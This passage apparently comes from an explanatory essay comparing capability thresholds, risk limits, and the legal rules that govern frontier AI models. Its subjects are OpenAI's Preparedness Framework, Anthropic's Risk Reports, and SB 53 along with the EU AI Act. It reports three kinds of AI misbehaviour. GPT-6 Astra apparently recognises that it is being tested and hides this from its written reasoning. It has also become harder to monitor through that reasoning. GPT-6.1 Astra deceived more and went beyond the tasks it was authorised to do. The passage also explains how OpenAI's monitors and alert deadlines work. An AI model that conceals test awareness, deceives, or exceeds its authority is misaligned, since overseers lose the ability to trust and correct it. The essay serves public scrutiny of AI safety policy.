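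Two later findings weaken this evidence. Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6 Astra is highly aware of being tested and sometimes doesn't reveal this in its written reasoning. A model that recognises a trap may avoid it for that reason alone. InfoQ's *GPT-6 Astra Is the First Model OpenAI Classifies as Critical for Cybersecurity* (2026) reports that Astra's system card also describes a substantial decline in people's ability to monitor the model through its written reasoning. OpenAI's second layer of protection depends on such monitoring, though it also checks the model's actions.

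The monitoring system uses detectors to inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything worrying to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 more minutes to establish that the alert is false, and otherwise they are expected to stop the work. OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as running the monitored models.

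The safeguards may also interrupt customers' legitimate work, including long tasks unrelated to security, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). In ChatGPT, a user may be able to review the flagged action, but if software calls the model directly, the task stops. OpenAI limited advanced cyber work to a small group of testers at first. It released the general version to selected organisations on September 3, and paying customers were due to get it "in the coming days", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026).

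The 2025 framework had been stricter, requiring OpenAI to "halt further development" for every Critical level until it had specified adequate safeguards and security. A later commentary, *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, pointed out that OpenAI hadn't yet worked out its response to Critical capabilities. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level.

On August 18, OpenAI announced that it would extend the framework, most of which dated from 2023, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). Two weeks later, before the extension was ready, it judged Astra by the 2025 wording. It had paused some training and continued smaller work under stricter controls, and it restarted its large run four days before declaring Astra Critical.

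Whether OpenAI kept its commitment depends on how strictly it is read. On a generous reading, OpenAI kept it, because it couldn't yet confirm the level in August and had put new requirements in place by the time it could. On a strict reading, "halt" means halting all development, and OpenAI should have published a general standard for Critical models before resuming. *Path to Astra* comes closest to such a standard. It requires safeguards that "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" misaligned actions, but gives no number for either. OpenAI had sixteen months between the framework and the August warning, which was enough time to write a standard.

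OpenAI has since published parts of a new approach separately. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 28, proposes requiring structured safety documents for any frontier reinforcement learning run to continue, and says OpenAI is still working on a framework for this. On November 16, *Our first phase of embedded assessments* introduced four outside groups, including METR, that will assess alignment, safeguards and monitoring from a secure room on OpenAI's premises. If they can publish what they find, that would improve on the September decision, which outsiders largely had to take on trust. OpenAI still uses the levels themselves, and rated GPT-6.2 Astra as High or Critical in November.

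### A model held back for its conduct

GPT-6 Astra reached the highest capability level and went on sale, but Reuters reported on September 28 that OpenAI had shelved its planned successor, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. The Wall Street Journal reported that it deceived more and had trouble staying within the tasks it was authorised to do.

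The problem was how the model tended to behave, which none of the anchors measures. Neither account attributes it to the model's capability level. A developer with perfect capability thresholds but no standard for conduct would have had no reason to hold GPT-6.1 Astra back.

The two kinds of standard still depend on each other. Suppose a model does a million tasks a day and exceeds its authority in one of every 10,000, causing 100 incidents a day. These are a nuisance if the model can barely write a working script, but any one of them might be a break-in if it can find unknown flaws in a hardened browser. A capability threshold can therefore determine how well a model has to behave before release. OpenAI's framework allows for this by accepting evidence of good alignment as one of the safeguards against a misaligned model, so a model that fails its alignment tests can lack a safeguard that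 its capability level requires.

### Fixed levels or published arguments

Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep its own models' risk acceptable whatever other companies did, and to pause if necessary. It now divides its policy into what it plans to do regardless of its competitors and what it thinks the whole industry should do. It will follow the industry recommendations only if it is confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same.

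Anthropic's reason was that if one careful developer stopped while others carried on, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that stopped could no longer do safety research on the best models. Anthropic acknowledged that this hadn't yet happened. It also argued that AI moves too fast for anyone to specify in advance which tests will show that a model is dangerous or which protections will be enough. It therefore replaced fixed safety levels with Risk Reports, published every three to six months, in which it has to argue that the benefits of its models justify the risks.

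Crossing a threshold still has consequences, mostly concerning disclosure. When Anthropic determined in November that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, its models became "highly capable" under the policy. Any Risk Report on such models now needs a full outside review if redactions would prevent a reasonable safety researcher from judging the report's conclusions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in Anthropic and can publish their disagreements, but these requirements don't oblige Anthropic to stop.

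In November, more than 1,000 people signed a statement organised by the Center for AI Safety that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". They objected that the company warns against self-improving AI while racing to build it, and the organisers cited its dropped promise to pause. Every developer can use the collective action argument, and if each one waits until the others are bound, the race that all of them deplore continues.

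The strength of Anthropic's argument depends on how long the pause lasts. At METR's current rate, rivals' time horizons would grow by about 9% during a two-week pause and 5.7-fold during a nine-month one. A company could lose its place among the leading developers in nine months, but hardly in two weeks. OpenAI paused for two weeks, accepted a 20% monitoring overhead and still released the most capable model it had broadly deployed. The argument is therefore a fair reason not to promise an indefinite unilateral pause, but it does little to justify refusing a short one.

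OpenAI's framework also has an escape clause, but a narrower one. OpenAI may lower its safeguards if it rigorously confirms that a rival has released an equally dangerous system without comparable protection. It must then announce the change, show that the overall risk doesn't rise meaningfully, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's.

Fixed levels, however, have a poor record of staying fixed. Anthropic rewrote its research threshold repeatedly in three years, and OpenAI's firmest commitment, the halt, left its standard undefined. Publishing an argument instead lets a company account for evidence that nobody foresaw. But a clever team can usually write an argument for going ahead, and METR found Anthropic's February reasoning inadequate even though it agreed with the conclusion.

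The two approaches can work together. Crossing a level could automatically trigger a modest action, such as a two-week pause in the largest training runs, and the developer would have to publish an argument before resuming. People under commercial pressure then wouldn't be the ones deciding whether to stop, and no one would need to have predicted the right safeguards years earlier.

### Tolerable risk as the line

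Capability matters only because of the harm it might lead to, so a safety commitment could set a limit on the harm itself. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) discusses limits of this kind. For example, a developer might state that its system must not raise the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of economic damage by more than a given number of percentage points. Regulators of other hazardous industries, such as nuclear power, already use numerical limits on risk.

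A limit like this can account for safeguards, the number of attackers and how well potential victims defend themselves, all of which a capability threshold leaves out. It also forces someone to decide openly how much danger is acceptable. OpenAI's framework does this only partly. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, but it requires only that safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk and gives no probability.

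It is hard to measure whether a model stays within a risk limit. If society will accept an added chance of one in 1,000 per year that a model enables a ruinous cyberattack, and 20 groups would each try once a year, then each group's chance of success has to stay below about one in 20,000. To show this by testing, with 95% confidence, an evaluator would need about 60,000 failed attempts in a row. If there are actually 2 groups, the limit for each rises to about one in 2,000, and if there are 200, it falls to about one in 200,000.

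Koessler and colleagues recognize this difficulty and recommend that companies use both kinds of threshold. Companies would first decide how much risk is tolerable, then derive capability thresholds from that and rely mainly on those thresholds when making decisions. In their view, regulators rather than companies should ultimately decide how much risk is tolerable. If risk estimates become more reliable, they could inform decisions more directly.

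### What the law measures

Legislators have mostly set thresholds by training compute rather than by jobs, tasks or autonomy. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue.

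Computing power is practical to use because a developer knows the figure before training ends and can document it, and the model can't change it by underperforming on a test. But it is a poor guide to what the model can do. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as in Anthropic's example, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 4 × 10²⁴ in three years, below both legal limits. Computing power can be used to choose which companies to watch, but it shouldn't be used to determine when a model has become dangerous.

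SB 53 also defines catastrophic risk by damage, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises* reports a similar definition in the document OpenAI wrote to comply with the European and Californian rules. Courts are used to counting deaths and dollars, so lawmakers are familiar with this kind of measure. OpenAI's voluntary framework sets a far higher threshold, so an incident that killed 200 people would count as catastrophic in California but fall short of OpenAI's own "severe harm".

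SB 53 uses the other anchors to specify how the damage has to come about. Any one of several ways qualifies, including "expert-level assistance" with a weapon of mass destruction, a cyberattack carried out without meaningful human oversight, and a model evading its developer's control. The first compares the model with human expertise, and the other two concern autonomy.

SB 53 lets companies choose their own capability thresholds. Large developers have to publish the thresholds in a framework, and the state can fine them up to $1 million per violation if they don't follow it. This gives a voluntary promise some legal force, but it also gives developers a reason to keep their promises vague, since a court can't easily find that they broke a vague one.

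The European code of practice is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign it have to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities, including at least one tier that their model hasn't yet reached. They also have to estimate when they will have a model that goes beyond the highest tier reached so far. Together these requirements come close to requiring an early-warning threshold. The code doesn't prescribe the tests, so two companies can still set the same tier at very different levels of capability.

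Members of Congress had made three major AI proposals by early December 2026, but none had become law. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model's release, so officials would have to judge its capability instead of relying on a count of operations.

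The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside AI companies, which would help with checks that outsiders can't make now. It would also let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow, turning a rate-of-progress threshold into law. Most of its measures would start 18 months after it passed. At the growth rate METR currently measures, time horizons would increase 32-fold in that time.
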